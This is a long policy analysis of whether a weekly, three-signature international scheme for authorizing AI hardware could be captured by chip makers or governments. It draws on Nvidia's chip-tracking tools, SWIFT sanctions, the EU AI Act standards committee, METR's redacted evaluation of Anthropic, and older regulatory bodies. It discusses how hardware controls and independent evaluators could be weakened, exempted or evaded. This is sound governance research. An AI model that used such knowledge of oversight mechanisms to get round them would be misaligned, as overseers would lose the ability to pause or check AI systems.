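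By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200 chips under these licenses and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the three bills, would bar sales of Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia evidently had considerable influence over American policy, but that influence was not secure, which is a reason to hesitate before calling it capture.

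### Security and trust

Nvidia made its most detailed case against remote control of chips in August 2025. At the end of July, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). China wants its companies to buy domestic chips, so the regulator may have had an industrial motive as well as a security concern.

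Days later Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports. He denied that Nvidia's chips contained any of the three and said they never should. He argued that a built-in off switch creates a single point of failure, so a hacker or hostile government that gained control of it could disable hospitals' scanners, air-traffic radar and supercomputers. He compared a chip with such a switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

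His historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in 1993. It protected conversations but let the government obtain the keys. Researchers soon found serious flaws, and buyers did not trust a product with built-in government access. The comparison supports caution about any secret or central key, but the keys in Buterin's scheme would only permit hardware to keep running, so stealing one would not expose private data as stealing a Clipper key could.

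The three-signature rule answers only part of the single-point objection. One stolen key could not keep the hardware running during a pause, but losing one key, or an attack on one institution, could stop every large AI data center in the world. A hospital that relies on a cloud service could lose that service even if its own machines were exempt. Any workable design would need a safe way to replace a lost key, and whoever controlled that process would have another power over the system.

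Reber's argument is weaker against a control that everyone knows about. Most of his criticism concerns secret backdoors and switches that operate without the user's consent, whereas Buterin's trusted chip would be public and buyers would know its conditions in advance. Nvidia distinguishes software that customers choose from controls in the hardware. Its new requirement blurs that distinction, because a neocloud that refuses Fleet Intelligence presumably can't buy the chips. But the tool reports on hardware and does not shut it down, so Nvidia has not broken its promise about kill switches.

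The trust argument is a good one, though it is partly meant to protect sales. Foreign buyers may choose Huawei if they believe the US government can turn off American chips. The Chinese summons suggests that merely proposing controls can damage trust before anyone builds them. An international authorization scheme might ease this fear by ensuring that no single government could turn off the chips, provided buyers believed the manufacturer had not kept another way to do so.

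### SWIFT and the states behind the firms

Buyers have reason to doubt this, because implementers often carry out the orders of powerful governments. The best-known example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions among thousands of banks. Like the banks that act on FATF's warnings, SWIFT gives political decisions practical effect, because a bank cut off from it can still hold money but has great difficulty moving it across borders.

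In March 2012 the European Union prohibited SWIFT from serving Iranian banks that the EU had sanctioned, while American lawmakers considered penalties against SWIFT itself. SWIFT cut the banks off and called the step unprecedented. Most of them returned in 2016 under an agreement that limited Iran's nuclear program. In 2018 the United States left the agreement and restored its own sanctions. The EU still supported the deal and updated a law to forbid European companies from complying with those sanctions. SWIFT still suspended some Iranian banks again that November, saying it was acting to protect the stability of the financial system.

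SWIFT was obeying European law in 2012, but in 2018 it did what the US government wanted despite objections from European governments. Its members depend heavily on dollars and American banks, so American penalties threatened them more than European ones did.

In *Weaponized interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman built a theory on cases like this. They argue that many global networks have a few hubs that everyone else needs. A government with legal power over a hub can collect information from it, which they call the panopticon effect, or deny others access, the "chokepoint effect". The government also needs domestic institutions that let it use the hub this way. According to NSI's summary of a talk, Newman has pointed out that companies built these networks for their own reasons, but the hubs still became levers for states.

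The AI supply chain makes both effects possible. Fleet Intelligence collects location data that American auditors can use. Nvidia also requires neoclouds to hand over their customer lists before it allocates chips to them, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). A government that could compel Nvidia to share those lists would learn who is renting computing power in much of the world.

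In November 2026, the Commerce Department required licenses for overseas data centers that supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, and for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, said that honest customers now faced another layer of checks and that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". He would still adopt Nvidia's tool if it helped his customers get chips. Nvidia's customers will accept conditions their own governments never set because the company is so hard to replace.

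Congress also wants to use chip-making machinery as a point of control. The MATCH Act, the third measure in the defense package, would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from two non-American companies, ASML and Tokyo Electron. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. ASML expects about 20 percent of its revenue this year to come from China. Negotiators softened the bill by replacing a complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies get American permission.

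The lesson of SWIFT for compute authorization is that neutral signatories may not make a neutral system. A signature that unlocks every machine prevents the three institutions from singling out a country, but it doesn't limit the companies' other powers over their products. If American law could make Nvidia change its firmware or withhold repairs, the United States could single out a country without capturing any of the three institutions. China would have the same power over users of Huawei's chips. State power is also useful, since probably only a government could make the chip makers install the check.

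### Reducing dependence on the firms

An open design would let outsiders check the trusted chip's design for hidden controls. In 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra, an open design for the block inside a chip that checks firmware when the chip starts. Competitors can evidently cooperate on this kind of component and publish the result. Fleet Intelligence is also open source. But a published design doesn't prove that a finished chip matches it, and most governments lack the equipment to check.

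Independent inspectors would therefore have to test chips from the factory and machines from data centers. They would need the right to choose the samples, because a manufacturer could otherwise send its best ones. Inspectors could also compare the sales records of TSMC, the chip designers and the server makers with what operators report. A company would find it harder to hide a large number of chips if several others, in different countries, had recorded them. This check would work less well in China's supply chain, where the government has influence over most of the companies.

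More suppliers would weaken each company's threat to delay or refuse. If AMD could deliver an acceptable trusted chip next year, Nvidia could not credibly claim that building one was impossible. The benefit would be limited as long as TSMC made both companies' chips, and more suppliers would also mean more designs to inspect. A regulator might reasonably prefer three or four well-inspected suppliers to a near-monopoly or a large number of suppliers.

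The public proofs in Buterin's scheme would let anyone check that all three institutions had signed, but they could not show whether the hardware needed the signatures to keep running. To test this, inspectors would have to withhold a week's signature from randomly chosen machines and see whether they stopped.

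## Early evidence from AI standards and AI oversight

No international body yet decides whether AI hardware may run, but companies and governments already compete for influence over the people who write AI rules and check compliance with them. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 experts about possible capture of AI policy in the United States. The experts mainly feared that companies would get weak rules, no rules, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. The channel they named most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews, was agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss. These were informed suspicions from when there was little AI regulation to capture. More direct evidence has since come from a European standards committee and the first evaluators inside AI companies.

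### The committee behind the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires risk management, suitable data and transparency for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in courts and workplaces, but leaves the details to technical standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and their joint committee, JTC 21, is doing so. A company that follows the finished standards is presumed to comply with the law, and for most systems it may check its own compliance.

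Experts draft the texts in five working groups, where they speak for themselves and their employers. Delegations from national standards bodies make the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts, after agreeing on a national position. A company with offices in several countries can therefore help decide several of these positions. Four organizations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment get EU funding to take part, but they have no vote. The Commission decides whether to accept the result.

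CEN and CENELEC publish no list of the committee's members, and their code of conduct forbids participants from revealing who else attended a meeting. *Bias baked in* (2025), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, identified 143 people who appeared to be involved, mostly through LinkedIn searches. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms, but most of those firms had only one representative, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei had four each.

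The true share could be quite different, because the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, and all 143 people really belonged to the committee, companies and consultancies would make up between 39 and 68 percent of it, depending on who the other 57 were. A consultant looking for clients probably has more reason to report membership online than a civil servant does, although Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who reports it. Some national bodies publish their members, and their lists support the general picture. Industry had 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch AI committee, and civil society had two of the 89 on the British one.

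The committee's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for a list of participants. The committee's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, answered questions and agreed that large corporations usually have more resources than nonprofits. He also said that many participants prefer standards based on best practice to enforceable requirements. He had published an overview of the unfinished work, a step he called highly unusual for a standards committee. The European Commission replied that an industry majority was "a functional feature" of highly technical standards and that civil society was better represented than under other safety laws. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) added that transparency is a key principle for standards organizations. The campaigners then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, and the Commission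 had to defend the process again.

Two disputes over the texts of standards are more informative than the head count. One concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. A Microsoft employee had edited it and was also the editor of the corresponding European work. According to an anonymous participant, big American technology companies pushed to use the standard to meet the AI Act's quality management requirements. Other experts objected that it covers an organization's processes, whereas the Act covers products. The committee agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where necessary.

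The other dispute was over the word "risk". In the international standards it meant risk to the organization, so a company could have weighed harm to people's rights against "opportunity and profit". A participant in both committees said nobody had challenged this definition at the international level until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law. The Commission confirmed that the definition did not fit the Act.

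In both disputes, the companies' preferred text started with an advantage because it was already an international standard. The companies still did not get it accepted unchanged, because their opponents could point to a law that required something else. JTC 21 therefore offers good evidence of influence but not yet of capture. Being an international standard is still a valuable advantage, though. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025) reports that most of the 11 AI documents CEN and CENELEC had published by June 2025 were adopted from the international bodies.

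The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the work on quality management by more than a year, and some participants suspected that large companies wanted the delay. The Commission had hoped to have all the standards in 2025. That December, ETUC (2025) described a new calendar with strict time limits for handling comments. Such limits may speed up the work, but they are hardest on small organizations. ETUC's representative said gathering feedback while attending the meetings was a full-time job.

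The delay also has an innocent explanation. Earlier harmonized standards covered matters such as the flammability of toys, and nobody had written one to protect fundamental rights. *Standardised bias?* points out that the methods for detecting and reducing bias in AI are far from settled, which may make consensus impossible. Whatever its cause, the delay can help the companies that will have to follow the standards. In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* of November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, then due to start in August 2026, until standards and other guidance were ready, with a final deadline of December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

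### Evaluators inside an AI company

Standards are of little use unless somebody can check what a company is doing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, got unusually good access to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR's staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly to analyze data.

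METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. METR worked from Anthropic's records and did not ask to test the unreleased models itself, so it was somewhat like a bank supervisor who has to judge a risk model from the bank's own data.

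METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It had the right to remove any nonpublic information from the published version, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

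This is a serious reason, because if fast progress is dangerous, publishing a guide to faster progress would add to the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so we can't tell from them which motive mattered more. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

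The inside access did expose a problem with Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a similar central estimate but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private version's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but says Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own early warning threshold by then.

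METR published this review on November 5. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests, but can't prove, that METR's scrutiny had some effect.

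Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Such ties could lead to cognitive capture.

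METR's record so far suggests otherwise. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and the company gave it more access afterwards. This is decent evidence that METR's staff will criticize the company, but METR had no authority to demand access. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and no law required it to let METR in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and rules out evaluators who own shares in the company they evaluate, but an evaluator without shares still depends on the company for the access it needs to do its work.

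Legal powers could reduce this dependence without making the secrets public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment but wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. Congress could then check METR's reasoning without giving rival developers the details. An international institution would have no such power unless governments granted it.

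### The Pentagon and its supplier

Anthropic has also faced a government that wanted fewer restrictions. The company sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

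*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes two conflicting court rulings on this treatment. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

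In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was acting as a customer, not trying to capture a regulator, and a military has good reason to worry about a supplier that can change a product already in use. Still, the dispute shows how hard a government can press a company that attaches conditions to its technology. Anthropic went to court, but even a company that wins its case may lose months of business. The United States also pressed SWIFT, which suspended Iranian banks in 2018 under the threat of American penalties.

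The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Buterin's trusted chip would give outsiders much more power over a customer's equipment, so a government could use the same argument to refuse to buy such chips and perhaps bar its contractors from buying them. The chips' maker would then have to choose between the authorization scheme and some of its largest customers.

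### Safety rules as protection for incumbents

The companies in these disputes mostly wanted lighter obligations or fewer disclosures. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now faces an accusation that he wants strict rules in order to hold back competitors.

At the end of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for developers of the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training. To keep AI from improving itself too quickly, a company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

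Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that in September, after an earlier essay by Amodei, Sacks had already asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (Political Wire, 2026) also raises the suspicion that the companies want rules that would "block new competitors".

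Some people who favor regulation are suspicious too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says Anthropic has supported regulation even when this led to accusations of regulatory capture.

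A reasonable answer to Sacks's question is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't, so one that sincerely fears the race would want a rule for everyone. But a company that wanted to hold back its rivals would ask for the same rule. Karpf notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably to the September essay, which makes it less likely that the plan would help Anthropic alone. The leading companies could still benefit together at the expense of newcomers.

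We could better judge Anthropic's motives if we knew the details of the waiting period. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead of a competitor. If the rule applied only to the most advanced model in the industry, a 90-day wait would cut that lead to about three months, so greed would be an unlikely motive for seeking it. If every company had to wait 90 days at the same stage, Anthropic would keep its six months. Large companies can also more easily afford audits and resident evaluators, as they can drug trials, so a law that exempted developers far behind the leaders would be harder to explain as a barrier to entry.

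Whether Anthropic acts against its own interests is also evidence of its sincerity. It brought in METR before any law required it to, which counts in its favor, although it kept the right to redact. Supporting a law that let evaluators report everything they found to a regulator without the company's consent would be stronger evidence. If its lobbyists instead asked for thresholds that matched its existing practices and only its rivals would struggle to meet, Sacks would have a much better case.

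His charge is still a prediction. Congress has not passed the plan, so policy has not yet moved away from the public interest, which Carpenter and Moss's second test requires. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic. If the company is trying to capture American AI policy with strict rules, it has not yet succeeded.

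## What the cases share, where they differ and what they predict for compute authorization

Most disputes over AI rules are too recent to show a lasting shift in anyone's decisions, so a forecast for compute authorization must rest mainly on the older bodies. The table compares those bodies and the committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act. The last column shows how strong the evidence for capture is and, where it is weak, what the record does support.

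| Body | Who votes | Decision rule | Source of expertise | Who implements | Main channel of influence | Evidence of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Bank regulators | Unanimity | Supervisors, banks' own models | National regulators | Large banks persuading their home regulators | Moderate for Basel II; good for influence |
| ISO tobacco committee | National standards bodies | Committee approval | Tobacco companies' chemists | Laboratories, governments | Expertise | Strong |
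| Codex | Governments | Consensus or simple majority | FAO and WHO panels, company advisers | Governments | Seats and blocs of votes | Weak; strong for access |
| 3GPP | Mostly companies | Consensus or 71 percent | Members' engineers | Equipment makers, network operators | Expertise | Weak; strong for influence |
| ITU | Governments | Consensus on disputed standards | Companies and governments | Governments, buyers | Volume of proposals | Weak; good for influence |
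| FATF | Governments | Consensus | Evaluators from other governments | Governments, banks | Evaluators' judgment, members' power to block | Weak; results unequal |
| IMO | Governments | Two-thirds to adopt, simple majority to delay | Delegations, including shipping companies | Flag states, ports | Threats by a great power | Fairly strong, if the shift lasts |
| WHO tobacco treaty | Governments | Mostly consensus | Health officials, WHO laboratories | Governments | Access to delegations | Weak; strong for attempts |
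| Whaling Commission | Governments | Three-fourths to change catch limits | Its own scientists | Governments | Votes, including recruited members | Fairly strong for its early decades |
| Seabed Authority | Governments | Two-thirds of the Council to refuse a recommended contract | Expert commission | Sponsoring states | Contacts with the secretariat, exit | Weak; moderate for favoritism by staff |
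| Montreal Protocol | Governments | Agreement among the parties | Panels of producers, users, officials and academics | Governments, manufacturers | Expertise | Weak |
| EU AI standards committee | National standards bodies | Vote | Mostly companies and consultancies | AI companies | Texts from earlier international standards | Weak so far; good for influence |

### Features that go with capture

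The number of company employees taking part in a body's work predicts little about the quality of its rules, as the Marshall Islands' climate proposal at the IMO showed. Companies wrote most of the 5G specifications at 3GPP and sat on the ozone panels, and nobody has shown that the public got worse rules as a result. At ISO, company chemists did produce a bad cigarette test. The difference seems to be that few people at ISO had both the skill to challenge the test and a reason to want another one. Huawei's rivals at 3GPP had both, as did the electronics makers on the ozone panels. But rivalry doesn't help when all the competitors want the same thing, as the whaling countries did and most AI companies would.

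The decision rule matters mainly because it determines what happens when members disagree. The need for unanimity weakened bank rules at the Basel Committee, but the need for consensus also stopped the New IP proposal at the ITU.

Powerful states often get their way by acting outside a body's formal votes. The United States has one vote at the IMO and none at the Seabed Authority, but it could threaten shipping nations and issue its own seabed mining permits. It doesn't always prevail. FATF plainly criticized American company secrecy, and Codex refused for two decades to adopt the milk hormone standard that the United States wanted. Neither decision forced the American government to do anything, so it could tolerate them. It would probably be less tolerant of an institution able to shut down American data centers.

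A state's self-interest can also make rules stricter. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that American members of the Basel Committee worked to bring the standards for foreign banks closer to American ones and backed limits on banks' use of their own risk models. A government that had already restricted its own AI companies would have a similar reason to want foreign companies restricted too.

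### Independence on paper and in practice

Ranjit Lall, who argued that banks had captured the Basel Committee, later studied why some international organizations do their jobs better than others. *Beyond Institutional Design* (Lall, 2017) compares 53 of them, and his book *Making International Institutions Work* (2023) compares 54 over several years. Lall attributes poor performance to governments, which create an organization to solve a common problem and later use it for narrower purposes. Another school of thought blames staff who pursue their own goals and recommends tighter control by governments. If Lall is right, organizations do better when their staff can resist member governments.

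Lall measured performance with ratings that aid donors such as Britain and Australia gave for results, cost control and openness, among other things. In the 2017 article he measured independence with six indicators:

- whether staff propose policies
- whether staff draft the budget
- whether staff set the governing body's agenda
- whether that body decides by majority vote or needs unanimity
- how much of its contributions come from sources other than governments
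- how much of its income the organization earns itself

He scored every organization twice, once from its written rules and once from its accounts and a survey of its head.

The two scores often differed. Their correlation was 0.35, so the written rules accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in actual independence. (Lall calls this correlation statistically insignificant, but a correlation of that size across 53 organizations would normally be significant.) Independence in practice predicted better ratings in five of his six tests, while independence on paper predicted them in none. In the book's estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in independence in practice would move an organization from the middle of the performance ranking to about the 74th percentile. The same increase on paper would move it only to the 52nd.

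Two UN food agencies in Rome give their staff similar powers on paper, but governments control one more closely in practice. The rules of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) let its director-general propose policies and its members decide most questions by majority vote. In practice, committees of government delegates propose most policies, and members almost always insist on consensus. Staff at the World Food Programme, which delivers food aid, do use their powers. During the Cold War the programme approved projects in Cuba and Vietnam despite American opposition. The United States usually didn't try to block them because it expected to lose a majority vote. The programme has spent an average of 7 percent of its budget on administration, while the FAO has spent about a fifth for most of its history. But the FAO mostly collects data and writes guidelines, so its overhead would probably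 be higher even if governments left it alone.

Good performance may also cause independence, since governments have less reason to interfere with an organization that works well. When Lall tried to adjust for this in the book, the estimated effect grew, taking a middling organization to the 86th percentile. That estimate assumes an organization's partners, such as charities, improve its performance only by protecting its independence. Lall had acknowledged in the article that partners could also help directly by filling gaps in the organization's capacity, so the larger figure is less reliable.

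Lall's findings are harder to apply to capture by companies. His performance ranking doesn't measure freedom from capture, and the WHO ranked only 43rd of the 54 organizations although it had resisted the tobacco industry for decades. He measures independence from governments, so Codex's expert panels would score as more independent if food companies paid for them, even though this could help the companies capture them. His sample contains mostly aid, health and development organizations, and it leaves out the Basel Committee, Codex, 3GPP, the ITU, FATF and the IMO. The University of Oxford quotes him as saying that "only by preventing powerful member states from 'capturing' international institutions" can we make sure they are effective. That goes beyond his data, because an institution can be free of its members' control and still depend on an industry.

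Even so, his theory suggests that the institutions that would sign for AI hardware could struggle to stay independent. He expects organizations to be less independent where governments can easily see what they are doing, and every government would know within a week whether an institution had signed. The evidence for this is mixed. Organizations that host negotiations were clearly less independent than others, but the difference for those that monitor compliance was small and could be due to chance. Independence ratings also tended to be lower where members had very different foreign policies, though this result was statistically weak. Any institution that included both the United States and China would have that problem.

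Governments would find it much harder to follow the judgment behind each signature. In the 2017 article, organizations doing technical work were more independent, which Lall attributes to governments' difficulty in understanding what the organizations' staff propose. But technical work made the Basel Committee and ISO rely more on companies. An institution that assessed AI models might therefore be more independent of governments but rely more on the companies that supplied its evidence.

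### Where the pressure would go

Buterin's signatures would unlock every machine or none, so they couldn't be used to favor one country, as FATF could by keeping a country off its grey list. A company or government that wanted special treatment would have to get it before or outside the weekly decision. It would probably push for favorable definitions or an exemption, or try to leave the scheme.

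The definition of industrial-scale hardware is probably the first target. Chip makers know best what their products can do, so their engineers would supply much of the data for the definition and perhaps the first draft. A limit on the speed of each chip would affect Nvidia differently from a limit on the total power of a building, and a company might propose whichever limit its next product would avoid. The Texas truck rule suggests that a definition deserves suspicion if it depends on a feature that separates competitors but has little to do with danger.

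Haselmann and colleagues warn that governments with little say at the Basel Committee may adopt rules that mostly benefit large banks in other countries. Similarly, a country that rents all its computing power and has no part in negotiating compute authorization could have to accept definitions that suit foreign chip makers.

The danger threshold, the point at which an institution should refuse to sign, would have the same weakness as a bank's risk model. German banks underestimated risk most where a small change in the estimate saved the most capital. If AI companies measured their own models, their reported scores would probably cluster just below the threshold. Independent tests on a random sample of models could check this prediction, which would be wrong if the companies' scores matched the testers' equally well near the threshold and far from it.

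Once the scheme was running, the main pressure would be to keep signing. The earlier rough estimate of $180 billion in wasted equipment for a year-long pause comes to about $3.5 billion a week. That loss would be obvious immediately, while the benefit of a pause would be a disaster that did not happen. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for international limits but concedes that it is hard to predict when companies might build an AI that surpasses people at every cognitive task. An official who wanted to refuse would therefore struggle to explain why this week was more dangerous than the last. After 200 routine signatures, the institutions might also weaken the scheme, without changing its rules, by demanding proof of danger before refusing instead of evidence of safety before signing.

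If governments behaved like the Basel Committee's members, those that host the biggest AI companies would object first. They would gain more by threatening to withdraw money from one of the institutions, or to punish its smaller members, than by arguing about the evidence.

Great powers would probably seek exemptions for military computers, as Buterin expects. Even a small exemption would matter in a deep pause, for the same reason Huawei's small share would. A government could also leave the scheme, as Japan left the Whaling Commission, but only if it had hardware that worked without the signatures. Building such hardware takes years, so a threat to leave would be most credible during negotiations, or later from a country with its own chip factories. Secret stockpiles of unrestricted chips would be an early sign that a government was preparing to leave.

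Governments that wanted a halt that would hurt their rivals would try to influence the institution with the weakest finances or the most closely contested leadership election. The contests for the top posts at the ITU and the Seabed Authority drew heavy campaigning even though neither leader could stop an industry.

Chip makers and cloud operators would have the most influence before the scheme started. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that governments could probably verify many AI agreements without speculative new technology. Some agreements could rely on existing hardware, but others would need major investment to develop and install equipment. Companies could therefore have honest reasons to ask for more time, and it would be hard to tell such requests from stalling.

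Delay matters because old chips would keep running without signatures unless manufacturers could retrofit them. Suppose the world's AI computing power doubles every year, every new chip needs signatures, and no old chip retires. After one year, half of all capacity would still be outside the scheme, and after two years, a quarter. Refusing to sign could cut capacity by 90 percent only after about 3.3 years, and by 99 percent after about 6.6 years. Buterin was planning for a crisis perhaps five years away, so a two-year delay could leave the institutions unable to make even the 90 percent cut in time.

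### The arithmetic of three signatures

Requiring three signatures protects a needed pause only if the three institutions do not all make the same mistake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a pause is necessary but pressure gives each institution a 60 percent chance of wrongly signing. If they err independently, the chance that all three sign is 0.6³, or about 22 percent. If the same interests sway all three so that they err together, the chance is 60 percent, and the second and third signatures add no protection.

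Now suppose no pause is needed, and each of the three institutions independently has a 0.05 chance of wrongly withholding its signature. One refusal stops the hardware, so the chance of a wrongful halt is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. The table also includes a variant in which any two signatures keep the hardware running.

| Rule | How the institutions err | Needed pause fails | Wrongful halt |
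|---|---|---|---|
| All three must sign | Independently | 22% | 14% |
| All three must sign | Together | 60% | 5% |
| Any two must sign | Independently | 65% | 0.7% |

The two-signature rule would nearly eliminate wrongful halts, which might appeal to governments and companies. But with these numbers it would stop a dangerous system less often than a single institution would, because when each institution is more likely than not to give way, a majority of them is even more likely to.

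These figures apply to one decision, and the institutions would make 52 a year. If the risk of a wrongful halt were 14 percent every week, at least one would be almost certain within six months. Lowering the risk to 14 percent a year would require each institution to wrongly withhold its signature only about once in a thousand weeks. A lost key or a staff strike could use up that allowance, so the scheme would need very reliable administration as well as honest judgment.

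Deciding again each week also makes a long pause harder to maintain. Buterin wants a pause of one to two years, but the machines would run again in any week when all three institutions signed. For a 90 percent chance of an unbroken one-year pause, each institution could wrongly sign in no more than about one week in eight, assuming independent errors. If all three always made the same errors in the same weeks, the limit would be about one week in 500. Real decisions would not be independent from week to week, since refusing once might make it easier for an institution to refuse again, or growing losses might make it more willing to sign.

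One government would find it harder to sway all three institutions if they had different members and funders. The institutions would also need different evidence, because if all three relied on the same company's safety report, they could make the same mistake without being pressured.

### Limits of the analogy

The dozen bodies in the comparison are not a random sample. Critics accused most of them of serving companies or powerful states, and three of the others stand out because they resisted or reversed industry influence. Lall cites a count of 283 intergovernmental organizations in 2014, and many of them work without much controversy. The cases therefore show how capture can happen, but not how often it does. The sample could overstate how common capture is, but it could also understate it, because successful capture may stay hidden, as the tobacco companies' plans did until the American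 lawsuits.

Most of these bodies write rules over several years, whereas the signing institutions would decide every week whether an industry could operate. The whaling ban and the CFC phaseout are closer comparisons because both were meant to end a commercial activity, but whaling was already in decline and CFC producers could sell substitutes. International nuclear inspectors might be a better model for checking what governments and companies are hiding, though they do not decide each week whether reactors may run.

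No case in the table combines stakes as large as those in AI compute with control by so few companies. Five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power, and their governments and investors expect it to become more valuable. Pressure on the institutions should therefore be stronger than in any of the cases. It could also be easier to see, because a refusal to sign would be front-page news everywhere, and companies tend to lose influence when the public is paying attention. Routine weeks would get much less coverage, so a company or government that wanted to weaken the scheme would do better to try to change the definitions then than to fight a refusal in public.

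Governments might also resist pressure better than they did over cigarettes or bank capital. Much of the harm from smoking came slowly, and banks' losses often fell on others. A government that believed an AI system threatened its own survival would have a strong reason to support a pause, even one that hurt its national champions. But it would have to believe this before the damage was done, and much of the evidence would come from the companies it would be pausing.
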